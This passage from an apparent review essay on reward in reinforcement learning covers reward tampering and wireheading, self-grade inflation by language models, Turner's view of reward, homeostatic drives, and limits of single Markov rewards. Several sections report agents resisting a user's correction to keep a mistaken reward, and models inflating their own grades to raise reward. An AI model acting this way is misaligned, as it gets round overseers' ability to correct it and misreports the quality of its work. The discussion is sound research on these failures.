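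That last result is surprising if we consider each problem separately, but a model learns from many problems at once. Wilson, Huang and Huang (2026), in *Wrong Votes, Right Gradients*, report that in a typical batch, a problem's own contribution accounts for less than 1 per cent of the change in how the model answers it. A wrong vote therefore does little harm unless the errors on different problems push the model in the same direction. If 30 per cent of the marks are flipped at random, a correct answer earns 1 with probability 0.7 and a wrong answer with probability 0.3. The average gap shrinks from 1 to 0.4, so the model learns more slowly but still in the right direction. When Wilson and colleagues instead marked down the longest correct answers and marked up the shortest wrong ones, the same number of errors ruined the direction of learning.

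Answering 0 to everything is an error of this shared kind. *Collective Dynamics of Self-Reinforcement* (2026) explains that a change that shifts all answers in the same way, such as a preference for one number, is reinforced by every problem at once, while a change that affects one problem is reinforced only by that problem. In the paper's experiments, models that were confident at the start never collapsed, even with much longer training. He and colleagues, however, found that a model's starting point determined when it collapsed, not whether it did. The two findings are hard to reconcile, and both mostly concern tasks with a short final answer that a program can compare.

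One remedy is to make agreement harder to fake. *Co-rewarding* (2025) also has the model answer rephrased versions of each question. Its voting accuracy stayed stable on three models for which the accuracy of ordinary voting fell sharply. Another remedy is to keep the model's grades of its own work out of the reward. In *Does Self-Evaluation Enable Wireheading in Language Models?* (2025), models inflated their own grades when those grades determined their reward, without becoming more accurate, and the inflation was among the worst in summarization. Separating the grades from the reward reduced the inflation, though the models were still overconfident.

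### Judging a change by the present reward

An agent finds tampering with its reward function attractive only if it scores its future with the reward function it will have then. In 2007 Schmidhuber proposed that an agent should score imagined futures with the reward function it has now. Suppose the forager considers rewiring its critic to give a reward of 100 for every step it stands still. It predicts that it would then collect no berries. Its current reward function gives 1 per berry, so it scores that future at 0 and leaves the critic unchanged.

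Such an agent may also resist being corrected. Everitt and colleagues show that its resistance depends on whether it considers how a new reward function would change its later behaviour. On the grid with rocks and diamonds, the agent starts with a mistaken reward for rocks. If it foresees that the user's correction would stop it collecting rocks, it avoids the user and keeps collecting them. If it plans as though its present aims will never change, it has no reason to avoid the user, so it accepts the correction and collects diamonds, as the designer wanted. Even this agent could have a reason to tamper if its reward function affected the world directly, for example if others could read it and would cooperate only with agents that had the right one.

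False inputs can still fool present reward functions. Bill Hibbard proposed basing reward on what the agent believes about the world rather than on what it observes. An agent that tapes a picture of a diamond over its camera knows that it is only seeing a picture, so it gains no reward. This works only if the agent's beliefs are accurate and the reward function can interpret them. *Wireheading, the Delusion Box and Model-Based Utility Functions* replies that an agent with an inaccurate model will have simpler problems than wireheading, like someone who mistakes a pistol for a hair dryer. De Font-Reaulx's evidentialism similarly implies that an agent has no reason to fake reward signals, because it treats them as evidence.

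Some drives also seem to resist self-deception, including the knowledge seeker's and Gershman's proposed expected prediction error, but they depend on a record of what the agent knows or expects. If Gershman's agent could reset its estimate of a mastered goal's value to 0, the goal would look as attractive as when the agent first underestimated it. An agent with a novelty bonus could likewise make everything seem new by erasing its memory. Metoyer mentions this possibility but doesn't test it.

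### Is reward what the agent wants?

The proposals so far assume that an agent decides in advance whether tampering would be worthwhile. In his 2022 essay *Reward is not the optimization target*, the AI safety researcher Alex Turner questioned a more basic assumption. He argued that in most reinforcement learning, reward strengthens whatever computations in the agent led to it, and that the agent doesn't have to know the reward exists, let alone want it.

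Suppose a person trains a robot by pressing a reward button whenever the robot puts rubbish in a bin. Each press strengthens the thoughts that led the robot to do this, which were probably about rubbish and bins. If the robot later realizes that it could press the button itself, it may have no desire to. It may even avoid the button, because the rewards would make it care about the button and neglect rubbish. People reason like this when they refuse to try an addictive drug they expect to enjoy.

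Turner's claim doesn't apply to every agent. Ring and Orseau's reward seeker chooses its actions by calculating future reward, so reward is its target by construction. A learning agent could also come to want reward if it formed an accurate idea of its own reward signal and found that acting on it led to high reward. Whether that happens presumably depends on what the agent can understand and what it gets to try during training.

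Metoyer's agents fit Turner's description quite well. They didn't maximize their reward, since they could have more than doubled it by pressing the button once or twice and then going to the goal. But this didn't make them safe. Reward shaped their behaviour without their having to want it, and when a reset was available, it left them unable to do the task. Turner's robot can avoid the button only if it understands what the button does before pressing it, but an agent that picks at random among seven actions will usually press it within the first ten steps.

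## Whether one number can stand for many drives

Each of Metoyer's agents had several needs but learned from a single number that included the relief of all of them. Most reinforcement learning also uses a single number as the reward. An animal has to eat, drink, keep warm, avoid injury and find a mate, and what is best for one of these is often bad for another. Scalarization means combining such objectives into one number. The reward hypothesis implies that this is always possible, but its critics reply that some ways of balancing several goals can't be expressed as a single reward.

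### Reward as relief

Keramati and Gutkin (2014), in *Homeostatic reinforcement learning for integrating reward collection and physiological stability*, gave Hull's idea of drive reduction a mathematical form. They describe the body by a list of quantities, such as temperature and blood sugar, each with a set point, or ideal level. The drive measures how far the body is from its set points, and the reward is the amount by which the drive falls:

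drive = (Σ |set point − level|ⁿ)^(1/m)

reward = drive before − drive after

With n = 2 and m = 1, the drive is the sum of the squared deficits. Suppose the forager has a hunger of 4 and a thirst of 1, so its drive is 16 + 1 = 17. One unit of food reduces its hunger to 3 and its drive to 10, for a reward of 7. One unit of water would reduce the drive only to 16, for a reward of 1. If the forager's hunger were 2, the reward for the same food would be 4 − 1 = 3. The relative value of food and water therefore changes as the forager eats, although the formula stays the same.

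Squaring the deficits also makes the forager cautious. At a hunger of 4, one unit of food gives a reward of 7 and two units give 12. A certain unit is therefore better than an even chance of two units or none, which gives 6 on average. The forager can also eat too much. Eight units would take it from 4 below its set point to 4 above, for a reward of 0, and a larger meal would give a negative reward.

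This version leaves out competition between needs, because with squared deficits the reward for food is the same however thirsty the forager is. In real animals, though, hunger inhibits sexual behaviour, and a shortage of calcium reduces the appetite for phosphorus. Keramati and Gutkin model this competition by setting n > m > 1. With n = 4 and m = 2, a unit of food at a hunger of 4 gives a reward of about 6.98 if thirst is 1, but only 4.27 if thirst is also 4.

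Their main theorem is that an agent maximizing this reward also keeps its body as close as possible to the set points, provided it discounts the future. If D₀ is the drive at the start and Dₜ the drive after t steps, the return is

(D₀ − D₁) + γ(D₁ − D₂) + γ²(D₂ − D₃) + … = D₀ − (1 − γ)(D₁ + γD₂ + γ²D₃ + …).

The agent can't change D₀, so it gets the highest return by keeping the discounted sum of its later drives low. Without discounting, the return depends only on the first and last drives. A forager that starved for most of its life and ate at the end would then get as high a return as one that ate regularly. Keramati and Gutkin suggest that this is a reason for animals to discount.

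The formula is very close to potential-based shaping, with the drive as a negative potential. A shaping bonus for the first step would be D₀ − γD₁ instead of D₀ − D₁. This difference is essential because a shaping bonus can't change which policy is best, so a forager with a shaping bonus as its only reward would have no reason to eat.

The theory also explains some results that Hull's could not. In one experiment, animals received a signal before each injection of alcohol, which lowers body temperature. The drop in temperature disappeared over eight days. On the ninth day, the experimenters gave the signal without the alcohol, and the animals' temperature rose above normal. They had learned to warm up in advance, which makes sense for an agent that takes future drives into account.

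Food injected into a vein relieves hunger, but animals don't find it rewarding. Keramati and Gutkin explain this by assuming that animals estimate a food's benefit from its taste and smell. This would also explain why rats like saccharin, whose sweetness leads them to overestimate its benefit. But to explain why people overeat very tasty food, Keramati and Gutkin add a bonus for tastiness that doesn't depend on any need, so reward in their model no longer comes only from relieving needs.

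Researchers have since applied the theory to agents that move in continuous space. *Modeling long-term nutritional behaviors using deep homeostatic reinforcement learning* applies it to diet. *Continuous Time Continuous Space Homeostatic Reinforcement Learning (CTCS-HRRL)* (2024) cites simulations in which agents given a simple reward for capturing food did not keep their bodies in balance.

### The case against a single reward

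Silver and colleagues write that a single reward can represent "weighted combinations of objectives". Vamplew, Smith and colleagues (2021) reply in *Scalar reward is not enough* that weighted combinations can miss good compromises. They want agents to receive a list of rewards, one for each objective.

Suppose the forager has to choose one of three valleys for the day:

| Valley | Food | Water |
|---|---|---|
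| East | 10 | 0 |
| West | 0 | 10 |
| North | 4 | 4 |

If food has weight w and water has weight 1 − w, the valleys score 10w, 10(1 − w) and 4. For any w, at least one of the east and west valleys scores 5 or more, so the north valley never has the highest weighted sum. But a forager that needs both food and water to survive should go there. If we score each valley by the smaller of its two amounts, the scores are 0, 0 and 4, and the north valley scores highest.

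But the smaller of the two amounts, food or water, is also a single number, and a forager that received it as a reward at the end of each day could learn to go north. Rewarding the forager for reducing a drive, defined as the sum of squared hunger and squared thirst, would also work. If hunger and thirst both start at 10, the drive is 200. The east and west valleys each reduce it to 100, and the north valley reduces it to 72, so the north valley gives the highest reward, 128. The example is a problem for weighted sums of food and water, but not for single rewards in general.

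Vamplew and colleagues also point out that a single number cannot represent some strict priorities. Suppose the forager always prefers less injury and considers food only to break ties, and both quantities can vary continuously. Each level of injury would need its own interval of scores to rank the possible amounts of food, and these intervals could not overlap. This is impossible because each interval would contain a fraction that no other interval contains, and there are fewer fractions than levels of injury. The problem disappears if the levels of injury are whole numbers. For example, with at most 99 units of food, the score "food − 100 × injury" ranks every outcome correctly. An animal can probably tell apart only a limited number of levels, so this argument may matter little in biology.

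Their argument about changing goals is more practical. An agent that has learned separately how much food and water each valley provides can change its plans as soon as its priorities change, while one that has learned only the total may have to start learning again. They also think separate rewards would be safer, because people could see which objective an agent had sacrificed for another. They compare Silver and colleagues' pebble collector to a thought experiment in which an AI system told to make paperclips uses up all the world's resources.

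These are good reasons to build agents with several rewards, but they don't show that a single reward could never produce intelligence. Vamplew and colleagues accept that it could produce some abilities, such as learning and imitation. They think it wouldn't be enough for others, including social intelligence and the full complexity of human language, where an agent may want to persuade someone without losing their trust. But a single reward could include a penalty for losing trust, so the disagreement again depends on which ways of combining objectives a single reward can represent.

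### Scoring the average or averaging the scores

The answer can change if the forager chooses at random. Suppose it tosses a coin to choose between the east and west valleys. On average it gets 5 units of food and 5 of water. If its score is the smaller of these averages, it scores 5, and tossing the coin is better than going north. But going north is better if the forager is scored on what it gets each day, because the coin always leaves it with either no food or no water, for a score of 0.

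The first calculation gives the utility of the averages, and the second gives the average of the utilities. If the forager has to survive each day, the second is right. If it can store what it finds, it might do better with the coin, since after a hundred days it would have about 500 units of each. We could still get the right answer in that case by scoring the whole hundred days as one outcome and averaging the scores over the ways those days might go.

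Reinforcement learning maximizes an average, so a single reward can represent the average of the utilities but not the utility of the averages. Whatever scores we give the east and west valleys, the average score for the coin toss is halfway between them, so it can't be higher than both. But the smaller-average rule does score the coin toss higher, giving it 5 and each valley 0.

### Tasks with no Markov reward

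Even a task with one simple goal can be impossible to express as a Markov reward, which depends only on the current state and action. Suppose there are two states, x and y, and the agent can go left or right in each. Its choice doesn't affect which state comes next. The task is to go in the same direction in both states, and either direction is acceptable.

Let X and Y be the discounted numbers of visits to the two states. They are the same for every policy, because the agent's actions don't affect where it goes. The four possible policies have these returns:

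| Policy | Return |
|---|---|
| Left in both | X·r(x, left) + Y·r(y, left) |
| Right in both | X·r(x, right) + Y·r(y, right) |
| Left in x, right in y | X·r(x, left) + Y·r(y, right) |
| Right in x, left in y | X·r(x, right) + Y·r(y, left) |

The first two returns add up to the same total as the last two. If both of the first two policies were better than both of the others, their returns would have a larger total, so no Markov reward can express the task. Abel and colleagues proved this for the opposite task, in which the agent must act differently in the two states. They also mention a grid version, in which the agent may go in any direction as long as it never changes direction.

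Such tasks are not rare. Abel and colleagues generated random sets of acceptable policies for small environments, usually with four states and three actions. For nearly every kind of environment they tried, some of the sets had no suitable reward. They also proved that a task can have a suitable reward in each of several environments but no single reward that works in all of them. This is a problem for evolution because an animal inherits one reward function and may be born into any of several environments.

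Adding memory to the state solves the two-state problem. If the state includes the agent's last action, a reward of 1 for repeating that action makes "always left" and "always right" the best policies. The reward is still a single number. If the forager's state includes the food and water collected so far, the reward at each step can be the increase in the smaller total. Abel and colleagues kept the state fixed because they were studying what a reward could express in a given environment. Adding history can also make the state enormous, as it does with exploration bonuses.

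Skalse and Abate (2024), in *On the Limitations of Markovian Rewards*, studied agents with several objectives and a rule for combining them. They proved that a single Markov reward can rank all policies in the same order as the rule only if the rule is equivalent to a weighted sum of the expected returns. This excludes strict priorities and maximizing the smallest return, except in trivial cases. It also excludes maximizing one return while keeping another above a minimum, which is how we might describe an animal that looks for food while staying warm enough to survive.

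Ranking every policy correctly is harder than making one particular policy come out best, which we can usually do by giving the agent 1 for doing what that policy would do and 0 for anything else. Skalse and Abate consider the full ranking more important because agents in complicated environments rarely find the best policy, so the reward also has to distinguish better from worse among the other policies.

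Their theorem concerns rules applied to expected returns, such as the smaller-average rule in the coin example. Adding history doesn't help, because an agent's history contains only what happened to it, while an expected return also depends on what might have happened. But an animal probably doesn't need such a rule. A forager that dies of thirst gets no benefit from having had a good chance of finding water. A reward based on what the forager actually collects seems more suitable, and a single number can express that if the forager remembers enough.

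Skalse and Abate found similar limits for caution and for keeping options open. A cautious agent may prefer a guaranteed return of 5 to an even chance of 11 or nothing, but no Markov reward can produce the usual kinds of risk aversion in every environment. Adding the return so far to the state can solve this problem. The instruction "always be able to get back to the start" is different because it depends on what is possible in each environment. A designer who knows the environment can list the states with a way back and penalize the others, but no ordinary reward function expresses the instruction in every environment. Empowerment avoids this limit by making the reward depend on a model of what the agent's actions can do.

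### Five conditions

Bowling and colleagues worked out exactly when preferences can be represented by a Markov reward. They consider preferences between possible histories, including gambles over histories, and list five conditions:

| Condition | What it requires |
|---|---|
| Completeness | For any two options, the agent prefers one or is indifferent. |
| Transitivity | If A is at least as good as B, and B as C, then A is at least as good as C. |
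| Independence | Mixing two options with the same chance of a third doesn't change which is better. |
| Continuity | If A is better than B and B is better than C, some gamble between A and C is exactly as good as B. |
| Temporal γ-indifference | Adding the same first step to two histories multiplies the difference in their value by a factor that depends only on that step. |

Preferences that meet all five conditions can be represented by a reward and a discount rate that may vary from step to step. The first four conditions come from John von Neumann and Oskar Morgenstern's theory of rational choice and are enough to give each complete history a score. The reward for a step can then be the increase in the score, but calculating it may require remembering everything that has happened. The fifth condition makes that memory unnecessary.

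An animal with several drives could break any of these conditions. It would break completeness if it could not compare, say, hunger with loneliness. It could break transitivity if it preferred whichever option was better for most of its drives. Suppose three places rank A, B, C for hunger; B, C, A for thirst; and C, A, B for cold. Then the animal would prefer A to B, B to C, and C to A, each by two drives to one.

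The smaller-average rule breaks independence. It scores the east and west valleys equally at 0, so independence requires them to stay equal when each is mixed evenly with the west valley. But an even chance of east or west scores 5, while west mixed with west still scores 0.

A strict priority among drives breaks continuity. Suppose the forager can have two berries safely, one berry safely, or two berries with an injury. If avoiding injury always comes first, it will choose the single safe berry over any gamble between the other two outcomes, however small the chance of injury. Continuity requires some chance at which it is indifferent. Animals don't seem to give avoiding pain strict priority, since Nissen's rats crossed an electrified grid to explore and hungry rats endured shocks to reach food.

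Hunger can break the fifth condition, which allows a first step to weaken or remove a preference between two options but not to reverse it. A hungry forager prefers food to water, but after a large meal it may prefer water. Adding hunger to the state solves the problem, as it did for the eating reward.

Extra memory doesn't restore completeness or independence, so these conditions are the most likely to cause lasting trouble. In experiments, people break some of the conditions. Bowling and colleagues reply that someone can have a rational goal and pursue it badly. This is convincing when there is a clear goal to compare the behaviour with, such as winning at chess. But if an animal's drives simply compete for control, it may have no overall goal to pursue badly.

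### Drives that look different distances ahead

Vamplew and colleagues argue that pain and hunger can't share a reward because pain requires an immediate response, while an animal can put off eating for hours or days. Pitis (2023), in *Consistent Aggregation of Objectives with Diverse Time Preferences Requires Non-Markovian Rewards*, shows that combining objectives with different discount rates consistently requires a reward that depends on history, not just the current state and action.

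In his example, a person chooses each day between play, which pays 0.5 and has a discount rate of 0.5, and work, which pays 0.3 and has a discount rate of 0.9. Adding the two discounted returns gives these values:

| Plan | Value |
|---|---|
| Always play | 1.00 |
| Always work | 3.00 |
| Play today, then always work | 3.20 |
| Play for two days, then always work | 3.18 |

The best plan is to play today and start work tomorrow. But the next day the person faces the same choice and again decides to play for one more day. The person ends up following the worst plan in the table, which has a value of 1.

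Pitis proves that a Markov reward can't generally combine objectives with different discount rates if the agent is to stick to its plans and be indifferent between options that are equally good on every objective. He solves this by adding a number to the state for each objective that records how far the agent has already discounted it. In the example, the person can use a discount rate of 0.9 throughout if the reward for play shrinks by a factor of 5/9 each day. Play is then worth 0.5 on the first day and about 0.28 on the second, less than the 0.3 for work, so the person plays once and then works.

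This makes the agent consistent, but it would be a strange design for an animal. After ten days, play would have less than 0.3 per cent of its original weight. If pain had the steeper discount rate, the animal would spend the rest of its life hardly caring about pain. Pitis also considers letting the weights recover, which would make the agent somewhat less consistent.

An animal that discounts pain and hunger at the same rate could still respond to pain at once and put off eating, because each moment of pain has a large negative reward and mild hunger has a small one. Pitis's result is a problem for a single reward only if the animal discounts its drives at different rates, and a difference in urgency isn't enough to show that it does.

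### A common currency in the brain

If the brain puts all its rewards on one scale, we might expect some neurons to track value regardless of what is on offer. In 2006 Camillo Padoa-Schioppa and John Assad recorded neurons in the orbitofrontal cortex, just above the eyes, while monkeys chose between different amounts of two juices. They used the choices to work out how much of one juice was worth a drop of the other. Some neurons tracked the value of the chosen juice, whichever it was. However, both juices relieve thirst, so this is only weak evidence that one scale covers different drives.

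In 2009 Vikram Chib and colleagues scanned people's brains while they made choices about snacks, trinkets and money. Activity in part of the ventromedial prefrontal cortex, a nearby region, tracked the value of all three. The study covered a wider range of rewards, but a brain scan combines the activity of many neurons, so separate groups of neurons for food and money could produce the same result if they were close together.

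Vamplew and colleagues accept that this region may represent something like a common currency, but object that its exchange rates depend on context, since food is worth more to a hungry animal. However, exchange rates can change even when there is a single reward. In Keramati and Gutkin's model, a unit of food is worth seven units of water at one level of hunger and three at another.

Benjamin Hayden and Yael Niv made a more basic criticism in 2021, arguing that the brain may not calculate economic values at all. An animal can learn which action to prefer in a situation without giving each option a value on a common scale. Signals that seem to track value might reflect something related to it, such as attention. If Hayden and Niv are right, consistent choices between food and water don't imply that any neurons represent their relative value.

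Evidence from dopamine doesn't settle the question either. Dopamine signals resemble the prediction error in reinforcement learning. Early recordings suggested that most dopamine neurons send much the same signal, but later experiments found more variety. In 2018 William Menegas and colleagues reported that dopamine neurons connected to the tail of the striatum, a region deep in the brain, help mice learn to avoid threats. In 2019 Ben Engelhard and colleagues recorded about 300 dopamine neurons in mice running through a virtual maze. Different neurons responded to the mouse's speed, its position or other details of the task, although most also responded to the reward at the end. Vamplew and colleagues cite a theory by Byrnes that distinguishes three kinds of dopamine signal, for basic goals, for carrying out movements and for learning from specific errors.

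Dopamine neurons could send different signals even if they all used the same reward. In 2020 Will Dabney and colleagues showed that some of the differences between these neurons could arise because some make optimistic predictions about a reward and others make pessimistic predictions about the same reward. In 2024 Rachel Lee and colleagues explained the results from the virtual maze in a similar way. In their model, each neuron calculates the prediction error for one feature of the situation, such as position, but all the neurons share a single reward.

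An experiment with salt provides better evidence that animals keep some rewards separate. In 2013 Mike Robinson and Kent Berridge taught rats that a lever signalled a squirt of extremely salty water, and the rats learned to avoid the lever. They then used drugs to make the rats short of sodium. The rats approached the lever at once, before tasting the salt in this new condition. A rat that had stored only one low value for the lever would have needed new experience to change its behaviour. *Homeostatic Reinforcement Theory Accounts for Sodium Appetitive State- and Taste-Dependent Dopamine Responding* applies Keramati and Gutkin's approach to dopamine responses that depend on an animal's need for sodium.

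Beren Millidge and colleagues proposed in 2024 that the brain learns a separate value for each type of reward and weights these values by current need. Suppose a forager has learned that a path leads to 2 units of food and 1 of water. If a unit of food is currently worth 7 and a unit of water 1, the path is worth 15. If the forager becomes thirsty and the two weights swap, the path is immediately worth 9. This is the flexibility that Vamplew and colleagues wanted from separate rewards, although the forager still adds the weighted values together before it acts.

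### One learner for each need

*Modularity benefits reinforcement learning agents with competing homeostatic drives* (Dulberg, Dubey and colleagues, 2022) tested whether an agent does better with a separate learner for each need. The agents lived on a grid with four resources, each concentrated around a different spot. Each agent had four internal levels, which started at 0.5, had set points of 5 and fell by 0.004 per step. It had one life of 30,000 steps to learn to keep all four levels near their set points.

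One kind of agent had a single neural network and a single reward for reducing the combined drive. The other kind, a modular agent, had four smaller networks, each with a reward for only one need. Both had about 1.09 million adjustable weights in total. To choose an action, the modular agent added up the values its four networks gave each action and usually took the action with the highest total.

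The single-network agent needed a long initial period of random exploration, and Dulberg and colleagues tried periods of up to 10,000 steps. The modular agent matched or outperformed the best single-network agents with almost no random exploration. Dulberg and colleagues suggest that pursuing one need provides exploration for the others. When the network for thirst leads the agent to water, the network for hunger gets data from places it would not have led the agent to visit.

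The modular agents also coped better with a sudden change. Halfway through the agents' lives, Dulberg and colleagues fixed one of the four levels at 20, far above anything the agents had experienced. The single-network agents then struggled to control the other three levels and did not clearly recover, while the modular agents kept them steady. *Having multiple selves helps learning agents explore and adapt* (2023), the fuller follow-up study, also found that modular agents coped better as the number of needs increased.

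However, the comparison in the 2022 study changed the reward as well as the number of learners. The single network's drive used n = 4 and m = 2, so its needs competed. For a network with only one need, the same formula reduces to the squared deficit, and there is no competition. With only two needs, each with a deficit of 4, the reward for a unit of food would be about 4.27 for the single network and 7 for the modular agent's hunger network. Some of the modular agent's advantage could therefore come from the different reward. A fairer test would give the single network the sum of the four separate rewards.

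The modular agent still settles conflicts with a single number, the total value of each action. The experiment is evidence that separate learning can help, but it doesn't show that an agent can do without a common scale.

Adding up values in this way can also go badly wrong. Suppose the forager is standing between food on its left and water on its right. Each is one step away and worth 1, and reaching either one ends the trip. If the forager waits, it can still choose either on the next step. With γ = 0.9, Q-learning gives these values:

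| Action | Food learner | Water learner | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Go left | 1 | 0 | 1 |
| Go right | 0 | 1 | 1 |
| Wait | 0.9 | 0.9 | 1.8 |

Each learner values waiting at 0.9 because it assumes that it will decide the next move. They can't both decide it, but waiting has the highest total, so the forager waits forever. Stuart Russell and Andrew Zimdars identified this problem in 2003. They solved it by having each learner base its estimates on what the whole agent actually does next. If the forager keeps waiting, both learners lower their estimates for waiting until going left or right has a higher total.

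## Whose objective an intelligence test should use

Even if a single numerical reward can represent all of an animal's drives, that reward will differ from one animal to another. Anyone who measures intelligence by the reward an agent collects therefore has to decide whose reward to count.

### Universal intelligence

Shane Legg and Marcus Hutter's *Universal Intelligence* (2007) is the best-known attempt to express such a measure in mathematics. After comparing psychologists' definitions, Legg and Hutter took intelligence to be "an agent's ability to achieve goals in a wide range of environments". Their formula is

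Υ(π) = Σ 2^(−K(μ)) × V(π, μ).

Υ (upsilon) is the score, π (pi) is the agent, and the sum runs over every environment μ (mu) that a computer could simulate. V(π, μ) is the total reward the agent can expect in that environment. Legg and Hutter cap it at 1 so they don't have to choose a discount rate. K(μ) is the length in bits of the shortest program that simulates the environment, and each extra bit halves the environment's weight.

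Suppose the shortest programs for two environments are 10 and 13 bits long. The simpler environment then gets 2³ = 8 times the weight of the complex one. If we set the smaller weight to 1, a specialist that earns 1 in the complex environment and nothing in the simple one scores 1. An agent that earns only 0.2 in each scores 0.2 × 8 + 0.2 × 1 = 1.8. Deep Blue would likewise get a very low score because it could only play chess.

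Legg and Hutter favour simple environments because they think an intelligent agent prefers simple explanations. Asked to continue the sequence 2, 4, 6, 8, most people answer 10. The formula 2k⁴ − 20k³ + 70k² − 98k + 48 also fits the first four numbers, but it gives 58 for the fifth. *A Decision Theoretic Perspective on Artificial Superintelligence* (2025) welcomes judging decisions across many environments but rejects this appeal to simplicity. No program can calculate K for every environment, so Legg and Hutter present Υ as a definition rather than a test anyone could run.

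The reward in V comes from the environment, which sends the agent a number at every step. Legg and Hutter assume that the agent tries to maximize this number, so a tester can set a new goal by changing what the environment rewards. They had considered building a goal into each agent instead, but that would have limited the agent to one goal. Explaining goals in words would have ruled out any agent that can't understand language, including dogs and cats.

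This works if the tester can connect the number directly to the agent's learning rule. But an animal computes its reward in its own brain, so showing a bird a number won't necessarily make the bird care about it. The formula still gives the bird a score, because the score depends only on what the bird does and not on what it learns from.

### Scoring two birds

Suppose we turn the worm-hunting grid into one of these environments and give a reward of 0.0001 per worm, which keeps the total below 1. In 10,000 steps, Singh and colleagues' bird with the designer's reward scores about 0.00011. The bird with the extra reward for neglected actions scores about 0.041, 376 times as much. This factor depends on the length of the test, because the first bird gets stuck after about one worm. Over the 200,000 steps that Sorg and colleagues used, the factor is about 8,700.

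We can't rank the birds by scoring each on its own reward. The bird with the designer's reward gets 1 per worm, for an average total of 1.086. The other bird gets about 60 from worms, plus a bonus that would come to about 9,300 if it kept touring the three row ends. If we multiplied the first bird's reward by 10,000, its total would rise to 10,860 and put it ahead, but it would make the same moves and eat no more worms.

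Dividing each total by the most that the bird could have earned removes the effect of scale, but it also gives a perfect score to any bird with a constant reward. A bird that receives 1 at every step earns 10,000 out of a possible 10,000 without leaving its starting cell. Singh and colleagues tested a bird whose reward was always 0. No behavior, including eating, earned it more than any other, so it moved at random and ate about 60 worms.

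Legg and Hutter describe a similar case, a complex environment where the reward is always at its maximum and doing nothing is optimal. Every agent earns the same reward there, so the environment doesn't change how their measure ranks agents. A constant reward is a problem only when each agent is scored by its own reward function.

### The designer's objective

Sorg and colleagues score every agent on the designer's objective, which makes good sense for agents that people build. It puts all the agents on one scale, and none can raise its score by having an easy goal. Someone who wants a robot to collect worms has no reason to care how much internal reward the robot gets.

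But a score on the designer's objective measures more than the agent's intelligence. Sutton and Barto count the process that computes reward as part of the environment. The two birds learn their models and plan in exactly the same way, so they contain the same agent. The factor of 376 then reflects a difference in their internal environments. We could avoid this conclusion by counting the whole bird as the agent, but then stronger wings could also make a bird more intelligent.

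The results are stranger when evolution is the designer and the test measures reproductive success. A bacterium can leave more descendants in a day than a person does in a lifetime, so it would outscore her. A person who uses contraception would score poorly however well she manages the rest of her life. The best reply is to test people in the conditions in which humans evolved, where their desires may have served fitness well. But that test wouldn't measure how well people handle the world they live in now.

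Armstrong and Mindermann (2017), in *Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents*, consider the related idea that people's apparent mistakes might be the best use of limited thinking in ancestral environments. They object that this idea assumes people's goals are roughly the same as evolution's, an assumption they call certainly false.

### The agent's own reward

The best argument for scoring agents by their own rewards is that it seems unfair to call someone unintelligent for failing at something she never wanted to do. A woman who wants two children and a career, and gets both, doesn't seem to have failed at anything. The psychologist Robert Sternberg, whom Legg and Hutter quote, defines intelligence as "your skill in achieving whatever it is you want to attain", and points out that one person may want good grades while another wants to play basketball.

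By this standard, though, a wireheading agent appears highly intelligent. Ring and Orseau's reward seeker gets the maximum reward at every step once it uses a delusion box. We could correct for this by applying the agent's original reward function to what really happened, but that doesn't help with an agent whose reward was constant from the start. We could refuse to count trivial goals, but then someone other than the agent would decide which goals count.

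The ranking can be even odder when agents choose their own goals. By Gershman's expected prediction error, a forager that has mastered every cell scores below a beginner that still underestimates what it can achieve. Gershman proposed the measure for choosing goals, not for comparing agents. He notes that ordinary objectives can be applied in the same way to any agent because their definitions don't depend on the agent's features.

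### Working out what an agent wants

To score an agent by its own reward, we have to know what that reward is. Singh and colleagues could read it from their program. With an animal, we might have to infer it from behaviour, a problem computer scientists call inverse reinforcement learning. Andrew Ng and Stuart Russell studied this problem in *Algorithms for inverse reinforcement learning* (2000), partly as a way to find out what reward a natural system is optimizing.

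Even if we assume the behaviour is optimal, many reward functions fit it. A forager that walks straight to the bush might get 1 for eating, 5 for eating, or −1 for every step before it eats. A reward of 0 everywhere would also fit, because it makes every behaviour optimal.

Watching the agent in other environments can rule out some of these candidates. If we move the bush and the forager follows it, the forager probably wasn't seeking the north-east corner for its own sake. Amin, Jiang and Singh study a program that acts for a person in a series of tasks. Whenever the program surprises the person by acting suboptimally, the person demonstrates the right behaviour. The program tries to keep these surprises few. In 2021 Haoyang Cao, Samuel Cohen and Łukasz Szpruch proved that behaviour in sufficiently different environments can reveal the reward, except for an added constant. Their proof assumes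 that the agent chooses randomly in a known way and is more likely to take better actions.

Armstrong and Mindermann ask what happens when we don't know how the agent makes mistakes. They explain behaviour by a pair, a reward function and a planner that turns the reward function into actions. For a forager that always goes straight to the bush, four of the possible pairs are:

| Reward | Planner | Success by this reward |
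|---|---|---|
| 1 for eating | Chooses the best plan | Perfect |
| −1 for eating | Chooses the worst plan | As bad as possible |
| 1 for doing whatever the forager in fact does | Chooses the highest immediate reward | Perfect |
| Always 0 | Goes to the bush regardless of reward | Perfect |

All four pairs can predict the same behaviour in every environment, so we can't tell which is right by observing more. We would therefore judge the same forager perfectly competent or perfectly incompetent, depending on the reward we attribute to it.

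Armstrong and Mindermann show that choosing the simplest pair, meaning the one with the shortest program, doesn't help. Any pair determines the forager's behaviour, so a program for the pair needs only a little extra code to produce the behaviour. A program for the behaviour needs only a little extra code to produce either of the last two pairs in the table, so those two are close to the simplest possible. Simplicity also can't distinguish a forager that loves berries from one that hates them, since reversing both the reward and the planner adds very little code.

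They also argue, without proving it, that any believable account of a real person is much more complex. In one experiment, the last digits of people's social security numbers affected how much they would pay for goods. A full account would have to explain why this effect seems stronger for chocolate than for wine.

Armstrong and Mindermann conclude that we need assumptions about which rewards are likely and what counts as a mistake, and that we can't get these from observation alone. People must already share some of these assumptions, because they often agree about what other people want. In 2019 Rohin Shah and colleagues had a program learn how a simulated person plans, instead of assuming it. This could work better than assuming the wrong kind of mistake, but the learned planner was so inexact that its errors outweighed the benefit.

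These results concern evidence from behaviour, but researchers can sometimes also look inside the agent. The experimenters who switched on hunger neurons in mice got evidence about the animals' rewards that they couldn't have got by watching the mice eat. Still, nobody can yet read a person's complete reward function from the brain.

### Goals set by the tester

Universal intelligence measures competence across many assigned goals, so a tester doesn't have to discover what each agent wants. Every agent faces the same tasks, and the ability to take up new goals seems to be a large part of intelligence. Using many environments also reduces the effect of luck. In an example from Legg and Hutter, a questioner gives you $10 each time you say "yes" but shoots you if you say it in the thirteenth round. Someone not intelligent enough to notice the pattern might say "no" in that round and survive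 by luck, but wouldn't do well across many such games.

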